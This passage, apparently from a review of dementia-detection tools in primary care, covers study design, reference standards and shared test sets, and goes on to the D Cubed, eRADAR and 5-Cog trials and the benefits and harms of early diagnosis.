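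A study of 4,100 people would be large enough to estimate only the tool's overall sensitivity. If they came equally from four countries, each country would have about 62 cases and a margin of error of 10 points, so a true sensitivity of 80% could look like 70% in one country and 90% in another. Reducing the margin to 5 points in every country would take about 16,400 people. Few funders would pay for that, so a more realistic aim is to have enough cases in each important subgroup to detect a serious failure.

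For comparison, 118 people developed dementia in BrainSee's validation, which would give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points at a sensitivity of 80%. Leaving out 209 people was a larger problem than the sample size, which was not especially small.

### Assessing only some of the unflagged patients

A full assessment with an informant interview and a panel takes hours of skilled time, and most of those 4,100 assessments would go to healthy people the tool didn't flag. Researchers can save money by assessing everyone the tool flags and only a random sample of the rest, a design called partial verification.

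With a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, the tool would flag 968 of the 4,100 patients, 197 of them with dementia. Among the 3,132 unflagged patients, 49 would have dementia. Suppose the researchers assess a quarter of the unflagged patients, 783 people, and find 12 cases. Each case represents four, so they estimate that the tool missed 48. Without this weighting, they would count only 12 missed cases against the 197 detected, and sensitivity would appear to be 94%.

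| Share of unflagged patients assessed | Total assessments | Missed cases found | Margin on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,100 | 49 | ±5 points |
| Half | 2,534 | 25 | ±7 points |
| A quarter | 1,751 | 12 | ±9 points |
| A tenth | 1,281 | 5 | ±14 points |

*Calculated for a tool with 80% sensitivity and specificity, at 6% prevalence. With very few missed cases, the margins are rough.*

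Assessing a quarter of the unflagged patients cuts the work by more than half but nearly doubles the margin. The estimate now depends on about 12 people, and finding 8 or 16 instead would change it considerably. Researchers could compensate by running the tool on more patients, which costs almost nothing. But to get the margin back to 5 points, they would need to score about 13,800 people and assess about 5,900 of them, which is more work than assessing all of the original 4,100. So in this example, partial verification saves money only if the researchers can accept a less precise estimate of sensitivity.

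Often they can. The design loses no precision on positive predictive value, because everyone flagged still gets an assessment. In the example, researchers would estimate that 20% of flagged patients have dementia, to within about 2.5 percentage points. A practice deciding whether it can cope with the extra appointments needs that number more than an exact sensitivity. Researchers can also recover some precision by assessing a larger share of patients who score just below the cut-off, where missed cases are more likely, and weighting the results to account for this.

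The random sample also helps with blinding. If researchers invited only flagged patients, every assessor would know that the tool had flagged the person they were assessing. Inviting unflagged patients too, and not telling assessors who was flagged, prevents this. A team that assesses only flagged patients also can't calculate sensitivity, because it doesn't know how many cases the tool missed.

### Disagreement about what counts as dementia

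All of this assumes that clinicians in different countries would diagnose dementia in the same people. They may not, mainly because a diagnosis requires that the condition interfere with daily life, and people's everyday tasks differ. A retired accountant who can no longer manage a bank account has plainly declined, but a man of the same age whose wife has always handled the money may have declined just as much without anyone noticing. In an extended family that doesn't expect a grandmother to cook or shop, an informant may honestly report that she has no difficulty.

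How the panel classifies patients on the border between mild cognitive impairment and dementia can change a tool's measured accuracy. If 60 patients in a sample clearly have dementia and another 10 are borderline, counting those 10 as dementia raises the number of cases by a sixth. The tool will probably miss a larger share of the borderline patients, so a panel that counts them will measure a lower sensitivity than one that doesn't. Researchers could reduce this problem by recording how well each patient manages specific tasks and reporting accuracy under both a strict and a broad definition of dementia.

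Researchers disagree more fundamentally about how to define Alzheimer's disease. Since 2018, some have sought to define it by biomarkers alone, such as amyloid in the brain, and the US Alzheimer's Association's latest criteria go further in this direction. In *Alzheimer disease as a clinical-biological construct*, Dubois, Villain and colleagues object on behalf of the International Working Group, which also issues criteria, and argue for a definition that combines biology with symptoms. A 70-year-old with amyloid but no symptoms has Alzheimer's disease under the first definition but not the second.

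A study's accuracy figures can vary widely depending on how it defines the outcome. A tool that searches health records for signs of confusion and falls might detect dementia fairly well and amyloid badly, while a blood test might do the reverse. The main outcome has to be the clinical diagnosis, because dementia is what the tool is meant to detect and what patients and families have to cope with. Researchers can add biomarkers as a secondary outcome to learn which diseases the tool tends to miss, but requiring them would exclude many clinics in poorer countries.

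Specialists in eye disease have tackled this problem by first agreeing on the reference standard. *Reference Standard for Validation of Age-Related Macular Degeneration Screening Algorithms* describes a Delphi process for deciding how to establish the true diagnosis when testing AI that screens for a common cause of sight loss. Eleven experts voted in each of the two main rounds. Specialists from the FDA joined the discussions but did not vote, so the panel heard from a regulator without committing it to anything. Dementia is harder to define than an eye disease that shows up in a photograph, but a panel could take on the same limited task of agreeing on a reference standard, with family doctors, carers and clinicians from Asia, Africa and Latin America among the voters.

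### Sharing data and test sets

Clinics could compare tools directly if every developer tested on the same patients. The diagnoses in this shared test set would have to be hidden from developers, since anyone who knows them can tune a model to match. The ITU and WHO project set out to build such a test set in November 2018. By September 2023 it had produced a design, but its document still lists only two members and leaves many practical questions for further study, including who would run the tests, how to prevent conflicts of interest, how to protect companies' software, and whether to publish a poor result against a company's wishes.

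Hospitals can't easily pool their patients' records, partly because of privacy law and partly because their computer systems are incompatible. ITU therefore proposes a federated platform, in which each hospital keeps its records and runs the software on them locally. This deals with much of the privacy problem. However, every hospital needs staff and equipment to run its part, and ITU acknowledges that many places, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, don't have them. Without those places, a shared test set could easily have the same gaps as the data researchers already use.

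The design also has some technical weaknesses. Each model must sort patients into four groups (Alzheimer's disease, MCI, normal cognition and other or mixed dementia), so the design cannot assess a tool that predicts a percentage risk over five years. It measures sensitivity, positive predictive value, F1 (which combines those two) and specificity, but not calibration. The test data would also include research collections such as ADNI. Many developers have already trained their models on ADNI, so its patients would not be a fair test of those models.

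Even a well-run shared test set would contain only existing data, so it could rank tools and weed out poor ones but could not replace a prospective study. It would also become less reliable with use, because developers learn a little about the hidden answers each time they submit a model and see the score. After enough attempts, a better score may reflect only that knowledge. The organisers would have to limit attempts and keep adding new patients, who would need to be recruited, examined and diagnosed as described above.

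## What have randomised trials shown so far?

Two US projects, D Cubed in Indianapolis and eRADAR in Washington State and San Francisco, have run randomised trials of tools that search health records. Both assigned clinics or doctors at random. So far only D Cubed has published a comparison of diagnosis rates. Its algorithm alone made no detectable difference to those rates. Clinics that also had a questionnaire recorded more diagnoses, but four in five of their patients never completed it, so the increase is hard to explain.

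### The D Cubed trial

D Cubed (Digital Detection of Dementia) tested the Passive Digital Marker, the algorithm that searches health records, and the Quick Dementia Rating System (QDRS), a questionnaire that involves no machine learning. Patients answer the QDRS's ten multiple-choice questions about their memory, daily tasks, behaviour and mood in under three minutes.

Boustani and colleagues ran the trial from July 2022 to July 2024 at nine Eskenazi Health clinics in low-income parts of Indianapolis. They randomised whole clinics, partly so that doctors' and patients' preferences couldn't affect who got which approach. Three clinics carried on as usual, three used the algorithm alone, and three used both the algorithm and the questionnaire.

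The trial included every patient aged 65 or over who visited one of the clinics and had at least three years of records, except those who had a recorded diagnosis of dementia or mild cognitive impairment, had taken dementia drugs, had a serious mental illness or lived in a long-term care home. An ethics board waived consent, so the 5,325 patients included people who would not have volunteered for a study. Their average age was 71, and 55% were Black.

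When a patient registered at one of the combined clinics, the record system sent an invitation to complete the questionnaire through the patient portal, the website where patients see their own records. A probability above 59% from the algorithm, or a score above 1.5 out of 30 on the questionnaire, triggered a message to the doctor's inbox. The message gave the main reasons for the result and recommended referral to Eskenazi's memory clinic. The doctor then decided what to do. In the usual-care clinics, the researchers ran the algorithm without showing doctors the results.

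The main outcome was a new code for dementia or MCI in the patient's record within 12 months. The researchers also counted diagnostic assessments, meaning blood tests, brain scans, memory tests or dementia drugs.

| | Usual care | Algorithm alone | Algorithm and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,724 | 1,300 | 2,301 |
| New diagnosis | 213 (12.4%) | 134 (10.3%) | 355 (15.4%) |
| Adjusted odds ratio | – | 0.84 (0.63–1.11) | 1.31 (1.05–1.64) |
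| Diagnostic assessment | 500 (29.0%) | 362 (27.8%) | 844 (36.7%) |
| Adjusted odds ratio | – | 0.94 (0.72–1.22) | 1.41 (1.12–1.77) |

New diagnoses were about a quarter more common in clinics using the combined approach than in usual care, at 15.4% of patients (355 of 2,301) compared with 12.4% (213 of 1,724). That is one extra diagnosis for every 33 patients. Boustani and colleagues conclude that the combined approach increased the diagnosis rate by one-third, which is close to the increase in the odds of a diagnosis (the number of patients who got one divided by the number who didn't). The odds ratio was 1.29, or 1.31 after adjusting for age, sex, race and ethnicity.

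The researchers had expected a much larger effect, with doctors diagnosing 6% of patients under usual care and 13% with the combined approach, an odds ratio of about 2.3. The upper end of the interval, 1.64, rules that out. The usual-care clinics diagnosed nearly 13% of patients without any tool.

### Who received the extra diagnoses

The questionnaire may explain the difference between the two tool arms by having picked up patients whom the algorithm missed, but only 476 of the 2,301 patients in the combined clinics (20.7%) completed it. The published figures for the other 1,825 make it possible to work out how many of the diagnoses were in patients who had completed the questionnaire.

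| Patients in the combined clinics | Number | New diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No questionnaire, flagged by the algorithm | 663 | 159 (24.0%) |
| No questionnaire, not flagged | 1,162 | 131 (11.3%) |
| Completed the questionnaire | 476 | 65 (13.7%) |
| All | 2,301 | 355 (15.4%) |

*The number of diagnoses in the third row is calculated by subtraction.*

At the usual-care rate, the combined clinics would have recorded about 284 diagnoses, but they recorded 71 more. If the people who completed the questionnaire would otherwise have been diagnosed at that rate, they account for only about six of the extra 71. People who use a patient portal may well be healthier than average, in which case they account for more than six. But most of the extra diagnoses seem to have gone to patients who gave no answers.

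For those patients, doctors had only the algorithm's message to go on, as in the algorithm-only clinics. Yet they diagnosed 15.9% of these patients, compared with 10.3% of patients in the algorithm-only clinics. Boustani and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may have made doctors trust the algorithm more. This could happen if a doctor saw a few patients whose answers matched the flag and then took later flags more seriously. This explanation is a guess, because the trial didn't measure trust.

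Another possibility is that the invitation prompted some patients to mention their memory at the appointment, even if they never opened the questionnaire. The invitation can't have reached everyone, because only 40% of Eskenazi's older patients had an active portal account. The combined clinics may also have already been better at diagnosing dementia. The analysis adjusted for patients' characteristics but not for how often each clinic had diagnosed dementia before the trial.

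The trial also cannot show whether the algorithm contributed anything, because no clinic used the questionnaire alone. A physician who rated the paper by Boustani and colleagues for a McMaster University service raised this point and doubted that the algorithm adds anything to what patients report. The table provides some support for the algorithm, because few of the extra diagnoses came from patients who reported anything.

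In all three arms of D Cubed, doctors diagnosed flagged patients more often than unflagged ones. The usual-care arm was in effect a silent-mode study. Nobody in those clinics saw the flags, so doctors' knowledge of the score can't explain the result there. But the flags were compared with recorded diagnoses, so an algorithm that had partly learned who tends to get diagnosed, rather than who has dementia, would also have done well.

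The messages may have been too frequent to get much attention. Even at the stricter cut-off of 59%, the algorithm flagged 36% of the patients who had no questionnaire result. Of the 663 flagged patients, 275 (41.5%) had any diagnostic assessment within the year, compared with 34.4% of unflagged patients. These assessments included routine blood tests, such as thyroid tests, that doctors often order for other reasons. The researchers had hoped that 66% of patients with a positive result would be assessed.

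The Regenstrief Institute, the Indianapolis research organisation where several of the investigators work, described the approach as requiring no extra time or staff. That is true of collecting the data, but the combined clinics also carried out about 177 more assessments than they would have at the usual-care rate, and these took staff time.

### How much can nine clinics show?

Patients at one clinic share doctors and habits of record-keeping, so 5,325 patients in nine clinics carry less information than 5,325 patients randomised one by one. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

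design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the average number of patients per clinic, 592, and the ICC (intracluster correlation coefficient) is the share of the variation in diagnosis that comes from differences between clinics. Boustani and colleagues estimated the ICC at below 0.01, but with clinics this large, even an ICC of 0.005 gives a design effect of about 4. The whole trial would then provide only as much information as about 1,350 independent patients, and the interval around 1.31 would be roughly twice as wide and would include 1 (no effect). The true ICC may be much smaller, but nine clinics are too few to estimate it precisely. The researchers did correct for the small number of clinics, and a separate analysis of clinic averages also found more diagnoses in the combined arm.

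The evidence from the algorithm-only arm is weaker still. Its three clinics had 27, 461 and 812 patients, so nearly all its data come from two clinics. Of its patients, 26% were Hispanic, compared with 12–13% in the other arms. Its diagnosis rate was 2.1 percentage points below usual care. A message recommending referral is unlikely to make doctors diagnose less dementia, so that gap probably reflects chance or differences between clinics. The same causes could have produced much of the 3-point gap in the other direction.

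The estimates also changed between analyses. *Digital Detection of Dementia (D Cubed) Trials* (Boustani, 2025), a conference abstract on the same 5,325 patients, reported adjusted odds ratios of 1.44 for the combined approach and 1.06 for the algorithm alone. The full paper reported 1.31 and 0.84. Correcting for the small number of clinics would widen the intervals without moving the estimates that far, so something else in the data or the model must have changed. Both versions support the same broad conclusion, but the differences are a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact figures.

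Researchers also took diagnoses from codes and did not examine the patients, so nobody knows how many of the 71 extra diagnoses were correct. The main result combines dementia with MCI, which is a much less certain diagnosis and calls for different care. In an earlier Indiana trial that Boustani and colleagues describe as having a comparable population, only about 3% of patients received a new dementia diagnosis. Counting MCI may explain part of the rise to 12.4%, but a fourfold difference suggests that recording habits matter a great deal.

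A second trial would be the best check. Kleiman and colleagues planned two D Cubed trials with the same outcomes, one in Indiana and one in Florida, but no results from Florida appear to have been published. The Indianapolis researchers have continued to work with both existing health data and patients' own reports. Regenstrief Institute's *Improving early detection of cognitive impairment in primary care* (October 2026) described how the two could together help doctors identify people who need further assessment. However, D Cubed's algorithm-only arm shows why identifying these people accurately may not change what doctors do.

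*Passive digital markers (PDMs) for Early Detection of ADRD* (Boustani, Prince and colleagues, 2025) describes new versions of the algorithm that predict dementia 1 to 12 months before onset. The study compared their predictions with diagnoses that experts had agreed on after a full assessment, rather than with diagnosis codes. However, it was a retrospective case-control study of 204 patients, and D Cubed's results don't automatically apply to the new models.

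### The eRADAR trials

*The electronic health record Risk of Alzheimer's and Dementia Assessment Rule (eRADAR)* (Dublin, Greenwood-Hickman and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan for two trials, one at Kaiser Permanente Washington and one at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Doctors in these trials receive the results of a memory test that the patient has just taken and never see the score that led to the invitation, whereas doctors in D Cubed received a computer's estimate.

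The researchers randomised individual doctors within each clinic and planned to include about 250, a much firmer basis for statistical analysis than randomising nine clinics. But doctors in the same clinic talk to each other, so some in the usual-care group may have become more alert to dementia, which would make the intervention look less effective.

At each site, a programmer calculates scores for patients aged 65 or over with no dementia diagnosis or recent dementia drugs. If a patient's score is in the top 15% and their doctor is in the intervention group, the patient gets a letter about the "brain health" visit, then a phone call if they don't reply within a week. A research worker in a role similar to a clinic nurse or social worker runs the visit. It lasts 30 to 60 minutes and includes the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA), a standard test of memory and thinking. If the results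 suggest dementia, the research worker advises the doctor to see the patient soon.

Patient advisers helped to design this process. They suggested the name "brain health" and, because they valued early detection highly, asked for a cut-off that would invite more people. The researchers set a different cut-off, the top 20%, for Black patients at UCSF. With the standard cut-off, eRADAR had found 32% of undiagnosed dementia in that group, compared with 51% in white patients and 72% in Hispanic patients.

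The main outcome is a new dementia code within 12 months. Unlike in D Cubed, MCI counts only in a secondary analysis. The analysis will include every high-risk patient in both groups, whether or not they attended a visit, so the result will show the effect of the whole process, not just the memory test.

We don't yet know how many patients in each group went on to receive a diagnosis. In an interim report, Dublin and colleagues expected 12-month follow-up to be complete by April 2025, though the registry entry that Syfrah reproduces gives January 2026 as the completion date for the UCSF trial. The preliminary results that Barnes and colleagues published in December 2025 cover 3,417 high-risk patients at Kaiser and 1,271 at UCSF. They include attendance and visit findings, but not diagnoses by group.

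Without waiting for the comparison, Kaiser launched a project in February 2026 to build eRADAR into its health records, as Lozano (2026) describes in *Closing the gap in recognizing cognitive impairment*. In the article, Dublin supports the tool by saying that half of the people with scores in the top 15% had dementia or MCI. That figure covers only the people who came to a visit, about three in ten of those the trial invited. The trial also offered no visits to people with low scores, so it can't show how much more impairment eRADAR finds than a clinic would find by inviting patients of the same age at random.

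Barnes, who co-leads the research, holds stock in a company that wants to sell a modified version of eRADAR, though a UCSF committee decided that this was not a conflict. Private plans funded by Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, also have a financial reason to look for dementia cases, because Medicare pays them more for members with a diagnosis.

### From flag to diagnosis

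The trials haven't reported diagnosis rates, but their preliminary figures show where patients drop out. The table applies the published percentages to 1,000 invited patients at each site.

| | Kaiser | UCSF |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and invited | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attended a visit | 290 | 310 |
| Results suggested dementia | 49 | 65 |
| Results suggested MCI | 93 | 96 |
| Results normal | 148 | 149 |

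The largest loss of patients comes at the start, where 710 of the 1,000 at Kaiser never have the memory test. If possible dementia is as common among them as among those who attend, about 120 of them have it, more than twice as many as are found at the visits. The number could be higher, because the oldest patients are the least likely to attend.

This also limits how large the trial's main result can be. If doctors confirmed dementia in all 49 of the Kaiser patients and would otherwise have diagnosed none of them, the diagnosis rate would rise by 4.9 percentage points. The same calculation gives 6.5 points at UCSF. The real gain will almost certainly be smaller, unless the invitation also leads people who skip the visit to see their doctor about their memory.

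More patients drop out after the visit. Hsu, Greenwood-Hickman and colleagues (2025), in *Patient and Care Partner Reactions to a Primary Care Brain Health Visit*, interviewed 38 patients and 19 relatives or friends, most of them after a visit that had suggested dementia or MCI. Patients and relatives often played down the results or blamed them on something else, and many were reluctant to go back to the doctor. Some may have been right to doubt the results, since a poor score on a short test can have other causes. But a diagnosis depends on a follow-up appointment, and the visit didn't reliably persuade people to make one.

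The proportion that drops out at this stage is unknown. It should become clear when the researchers report how many of the patients with possible dementia had a diagnosis a year later.

### Who accepts the invitation

A tool that uses health records can assess people who would never ask for a memory test, but part of that advantage is lost if they must then accept an invitation to a visit. Karliner, Dublin and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics Associated with Primary Care–Based Dementia Screening Visit Completion*, studied the 1,709 patients in Kaiser's intervention group. Of the white patients, 34% attended a screening visit, compared with 18% of Asian, Black and Latino patients. Attendance was 33% among people aged 65 to 74 and 16% among those aged 90 or over.

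Flagged patients were more likely to attend the visits if their doctors already had some reason to suspect a problem. Those whose records mentioned memory problems or MCI had adjusted odds of attending about 1.5 times as high. The eRADAR score made no difference to attendance, so the patients at highest risk were no more likely to be seen than the others.

The pattern was similar at UCSF, where Spanish speakers were also less likely to attend, even though the clinics offered visits in Spanish, Mandarin and Cantonese. Across the two sites, Barnes and colleagues found attendance 52% to 74% lower in the groups that came least. Offering visits in patients' languages evidently isn't enough to close the gap, and the researchers don't yet know what would close it.

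Low attendance in some groups can undo the effort to make the algorithm fair. Suppose a team adjusts its cut-offs so that the tool flags half of undiagnosed cases in every ethnic group. If 34% of flagged patients in one group attend and 18% in another, the visits will reach 17% of undiagnosed cases in the first group and only 9% in the second, even though the algorithm is equally sensitive in both.

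An attendance rate of about 30% is normal for this kind of research. The Regenstrief Institute's *Prevalence of Unrecognized Cognitive Impairment in Federally Qualified Health Centers* (2024) reports that 294 of the 844 people approached (35%) agreed to a cognitive assessment at five Indianapolis health centres of the same type as those in D Cubed. D Cubed's algorithm avoided the problem of low participation because it needed nothing from the patient, but its messages had no measurable effect on their own.

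### A trial without machine learning

The strongest effect on diagnosis so far comes from a trial that used no machine learning. The trial tested 5-Cog, a five-minute set of cognitive tests that doesn't require reading, paired with recommendations in the patient's health record. *Non-literacy biased, culturally fair cognitive detection tool in primary care patients* (Verghese, Chalmer and colleagues, 2024) reports the results from one clinic in the Bronx, New York, where 1,201 patients aged 65 or over who had concerns about their memory or thinking were randomised. Of the patients, 94% were Black or Hispanic, and 40% hadn't finished high school.

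Within 90 days, doctors newly diagnosed dementia or MCI, or ordered a test, prescribed a drug or made a specialist referral for cognitive reasons, for 18.5% of the 5-Cog group and 6.8% of the control group, an odds ratio of 3.43 (2.32–5.07). They newly diagnosed dementia or MCI in 10.5% of the 5-Cog group and 2.0% of the control group. Most of this difference was in MCI (7.3% against 0.8%), with a smaller difference in dementia (3.5% against 1.5%).

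The control group got more than ordinary care, because all 18 doctors and nurse practitioners at the clinic took part, received training on dementia and knew that every patient in the trial had cognitive concerns. They still did little for the control patients, which suggests that training and a general warning aren't enough. The same clinicians treated both groups, so what they learned from 5-Cog may also have helped some control patients, in which case the true effect could be larger than the trial measured.

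5-Cog did this without being especially accurate. In the 295 patients who took the MoCA afterwards, it had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 71%, slightly below the published figures for the Passive Digital Marker. The two tools were tested on different patients and against different reference standards, so these figures don't show which is more accurate. But they suggest that the way a result reaches the doctor can matter more than a few points of sensitivity. The 5-Cog result came from a test the patient had just taken, and 56 of the 63 new diagnoses were made on the day of the visit.

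Even so, doctors took action for only 106 of the 242 patients with a positive result (43.8%). If doctors in the eRADAR trial at Kaiser acted on possible dementia at the same rate, about 21 of the 49 patients in the earlier example would get further attention, and not all of them would receive a diagnosis.

Patients' own concerns probably explain part of 5-Cog's success, because they give doctors an extra reason to act on a test result. The earlier Indiana trial also used brief cognitive tests but didn't require patients to have concerns, and the tests made almost no difference to dementia diagnoses (3.4% against 3.1% with usual care). The two trials also informed doctors differently, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of patients' concerns.

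We can therefore learn little from the 5-Cog result about people who have no cognitive concerns, the group that record-searching tools are best suited to finding. But these people needn't be a clinic's first priority. In a preliminary study at the Bronx clinic, up to 40% of patients had cognitive concerns, and a five-minute test for them has better trial evidence than any algorithm.

The 5-Cog trial took place at a single clinic, and research staff gave the tests, so ordinary clinics may not do as well. Verghese and colleagues have begun a cluster-randomised trial in 22 clinics to find out. Dublin and colleagues describe another US trial, Toolbox Detect, which is testing whether older people can take brief cognitive tests by themselves on a tablet during their annual check-up. Self-testing would remove the need for staff to give the tests, but doctors would still have to act on the results.

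## Does being flagged earlier help patients and families?

A flag helps a patient only if it leads to a correct diagnosis and the patient then receives a treatment or service that does some good. Patients are lost at each step, and the losses multiply. Of 100 people with undiagnosed dementia, a tool with the Passive Digital Marker's published sensitivity would flag 76. If 30% of those accepted a memory test, as in the eRADAR trials, 23 would take it. If doctors then acted on 44% of positive results, as in the Bronx trial of 5-Cog, about 10 people would get any further attention. These figures come from different tools and cities, so 10 is only a rough guide, but with losses on this scale even an excellent treatment would reach few of the people who need it.

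### Two trials of screening in Indiana

Nicole Fowler of Indiana University led two randomised trials that tested whether screening for dementia benefits anyone. Neither trial used machine learning, but both are relevant to what happens after any kind of test flags a patient.

*Risks and benefits of screening for dementia in primary care* (Fowler, Perkins and colleagues, 2020) reports the first trial, IU CHOICE, which looked at patients. The researchers randomised 4,005 people aged 65 or over to short memory tests or no screening, and offered a diagnostic assessment to anyone who did badly on the tests. A year later, quality of life was almost the same in the two groups. Depression and anxiety after one month differed by less than a margin the researchers had fixed in advance, which is better evidence of no harm than the usual "no significant difference". But they also found no difference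 in how often doctors recognised dementia or in how many patients planned their future care.

*Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2020), by the US Preventive Services Task Force, reports that 66% of the patients who screened positive in the trial refused the diagnostic assessment. At 12 months, 42% of the quality-of-life data were missing. The trial is fairly good evidence that offering a memory test doesn't upset people on average, but it can't show whether a diagnosis helps, because so few patients got one.

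The second trial looked at relatives. *Benefits and Harms of Dementia Screening for Family Members of Older Adults*, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in April 2026, covers 1,808 patients, each paired with a family member, at 29 clinics. The protocol, *Examining the benefits and harms of Alzheimer's disease screening for family members*, describes three groups of about 600 pairs. In one, patients who screened positive got a list of local services. In another, they were referred to a programme that would assess them and could manage their care. The third group was not screened.

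Over two years, screening made no significant difference to relatives' quality of life, depression or anxiety, and they felt no better prepared to give care. In Indiana University School of Medicine's *Study sheds new light on impact of Alzheimer's screening for caregivers* (2026), Fowler argues that screening alone isn't enough, and that early diagnosis may help relatives when it leads to treatment and continuing support.

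Fowler may be right, but the trial could hardly have tested this. Only about 5% of patients screened positive (HealthDay, 2026), or roughly 30 in each group of 600. If two-thirds of them refused follow-up, as in IU CHOICE, about ten families in the referral group would have reached the care programme. To move the group's average score by one point, those ten families' scores would have had to change by an average of 60 points. The result does counter the worry that screening would alarm families in general. HealthDay also advises families to encourage older relatives to be tested, but neither trial supports that advice.

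### People who already have dementia

A specialist can usually confirm dementia once the patient attends an assessment. The response to the diagnosis is the weaker step. The USPSTF's 2020 review compiled the trials available at the time.

| Response | Trials (participants) | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Older dementia drugs, such as donepezil | 48 (22,431) | 1 to 2.5 points better on a 70-point cognitive scale |
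| Cognitive training, exercise and similar programmes for patients | 61 (7,847) | No clear improvement in cognition |
| Education and training for carers | 58 (9,139) | 2.5 points less burden on an 88-point scale |
| Care management | 17 (3,039) | About 3.5 to 4 points less burden on the same scale |

The USPSTF considers the drugs' effect on cognition generally too small to matter clinically, and some trials reported more falls and slow heart rates among people taking them. Most of the evidence of improvement comes from people with moderate dementia. None of the trials specifically tested an intervention on people found by screening. These people tend to have milder dementia, and their relatives may not yet have much burden to relieve.

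A large recent trial of care programmes also had disappointing results. D-CARE followed 2,176 people with dementia and their carers between 2019 and 2023, comparing usual care with two programmes, one run by health systems and one by community organisations. UCLA Health's *D-CARE study finds caregiver satisfaction higher with dementia care programs than usual* reports no differences in patients' behavioural symptoms or in carers' strain, depression or distress, although the programmes made carers more confident. A later analysis, *Patient and caregiver outcomes of health system community based* (2025), found that carers were more satisfied with both programmes than with usual care, but most other outcomes were no better. Confidence and satisfaction are worth having, but they are a modest benefit if a health service has to search thousands of records and assess hundreds of people to find the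 families.

Some possible benefits don't depend on a treatment for dementia. A doctor can look for a reversible cause and simplify the patient's medicines, the family can monitor the patient's bank account, and the patient can choose who will make decisions for them later. The USPSTF lists several such benefits but found no trial that clearly demonstrated any of them. Some families probably do benefit, but if only one household in fifty avoided losing its savings, a trial that measures average quality of life could easily miss it.

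### People with mild cognitive impairment

Even a correct diagnosis of MCI does not establish whether a person will develop dementia. USPSTF cites a review in which 32% of people with MCI developed dementia over five years, and other studies in which 10–40% returned to normal cognition over about the same time. Four trials of older drugs (donepezil or memantine) in 1,919 people with MCI found no improvement in cognition.

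The newer anti-amyloid drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, are the best reason to look for this group. They remove amyloid from the brain, and doctors give them only in early Alzheimer's disease. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) lists the usual requirements in *Screening-to-care pathway*: MCI or mild dementia due to Alzheimer's disease, tests confirming amyloid, MRI scans, counselling about the *APOE* gene and support from a care partner. People with moderate dementia generally don't qualify, so a patient whose decline goes unnoticed for long enough loses the option of taking these drugs.

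How much that patient loses is disputed. In lecanemab's main trial (van Dyck and colleagues, 2023), patients on the drug declined 0.45 points less over 18 months than those on placebo, on an 18-point scale of cognition and daily function. About one in eight patients on the drug had brain swelling, which often causes no symptoms but can be dangerous. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC draft minutes November 2025* (2026), neither drug will be rolled out nationally because the benefits are limited. A tool that finds people with early Alzheimer's disease is therefore more useful in countries that pay for the drugs.

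The eligibility rules also mean that probably only a small share of the people flagged by tools that search health records could take the drugs. These tools tend to pick out very old people with several illnesses, many of whom will have another cause of dementia, be unable to have an MRI scan or have nobody to act as a care partner. Checking who qualifies also takes specialists' time. *Review board improves access to anti-amyloid therapies* (Arrajj, 2026) describes how Sutter Health, a US health system, set up a board to evaluate cases for its general neurologists as demand grew.

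A more effective drug would strengthen the case for early detection. In November 2026, researchers presented interim results for diranersen, which targets tau, the other main protein in Alzheimer's disease. Volpe (2026) reports in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* that people with early-stage disease who took the 60-milligram dose had declined 38% less after 96 weeks than people who started on placebo. The difference was 1.09 points on the 18-point scale, more than twice that in the lecanemab trial, although the follow-up was longer and the patients may not be comparable. This was a phase 2 trial, so a larger one needs to confirm the effect.

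### Healthy people at raised risk

Doctors can offer a healthy person with a high score only advice about things like exercise, diet and blood pressure, which is good advice for nearly everyone. The score is useful only if it leads someone to receive or follow advice they otherwise wouldn't.

US POINTER tested a programme of this kind in 2,111 people aged 60 to 79 who had normal cognition but were inactive, ate poorly and had other risk factors. Half joined a structured programme with regular group meetings, and the rest chose their own changes with less support. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that cognitive scores rose in both groups over two years. The structured group's scores rose slightly faster, by about 0.03 standard deviations a year. People often do better on a test they have taken before, and the trial had no group without a programme, so it can't show how much of the shared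 improvement came from healthier habits. It also doesn't show that fewer people will develop dementia. The researchers selected participants with a checklist of risk factors, and a health service could do the same without machine learning.

A drug that delayed symptoms would be a much stronger reason to test healthy people. TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 is testing donanemab in people who have biological signs of Alzheimer's disease but no symptoms. The trial was still under way in September 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026). Even a good result would mainly support testing for amyloid, which requires a blood test or a scan, and a risk score could at most help decide whom to test.

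### The harms of a flag

Most people flagged by a tool for undiagnosed dementia don't have it, and researchers know little about how a false alarm affects them. For many, the harm is presumably limited to an appointment and a few weeks of worry. A wrong diagnosis is much worse, and it becomes more likely if a busy doctor treats a low score on a short test as proof of dementia.

The evidence on distress after a diagnosis is mixed. The USPSTF found that people who knew they had cognitive impairment were more stressed and depressed in some studies but not in others. The Indiana trials are reassuring about offering a test, but they can't show whether a diagnosis causes distress, because most patients who screened positive in IU CHOICE refused the assessment that could have led to one.

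A correct diagnosis can also be harmful. An 88-year-old with severe heart failure might learn that she has MCI, spend her last two years dreading dementia and die without developing it. Doctors call this overdiagnosis, and it becomes more common as tests detect milder conditions in older people. Nobody can tell which patients are overdiagnosed, because a doctor can't know who would have died or recovered before developing dementia.

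A diagnosis has practical consequences too. Drivers in Great Britain have to tell the licensing agency if they have dementia. An insurer may refuse to sell long-term care cover to someone with a memory disorder on record, and someone still working at 58 could lose their job. In its plan for updating its review, *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2025), USPSTF lists insurance status, driving privileges and independence among the harms it will look for, and fewer road accidents among the possible benefits. Giving up driving is both a harm and a benefit if the driver was unsafe, but only a harm if the driver was safe and the diagnosis was wrong.

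The last harm is to other patients. If a memory clinic can see 20 new people a week and already gets 20 referrals, a tool that adds two a week would lengthen the waiting list by about 100 people in a year. Everyone on the list would wait longer, including patients whose families asked for help because something was plainly wrong. In the UK committee's consultation, an old age psychiatrist objected to population screening on similar grounds, warning that services were already overwhelmed.

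### What the screening committees recommend

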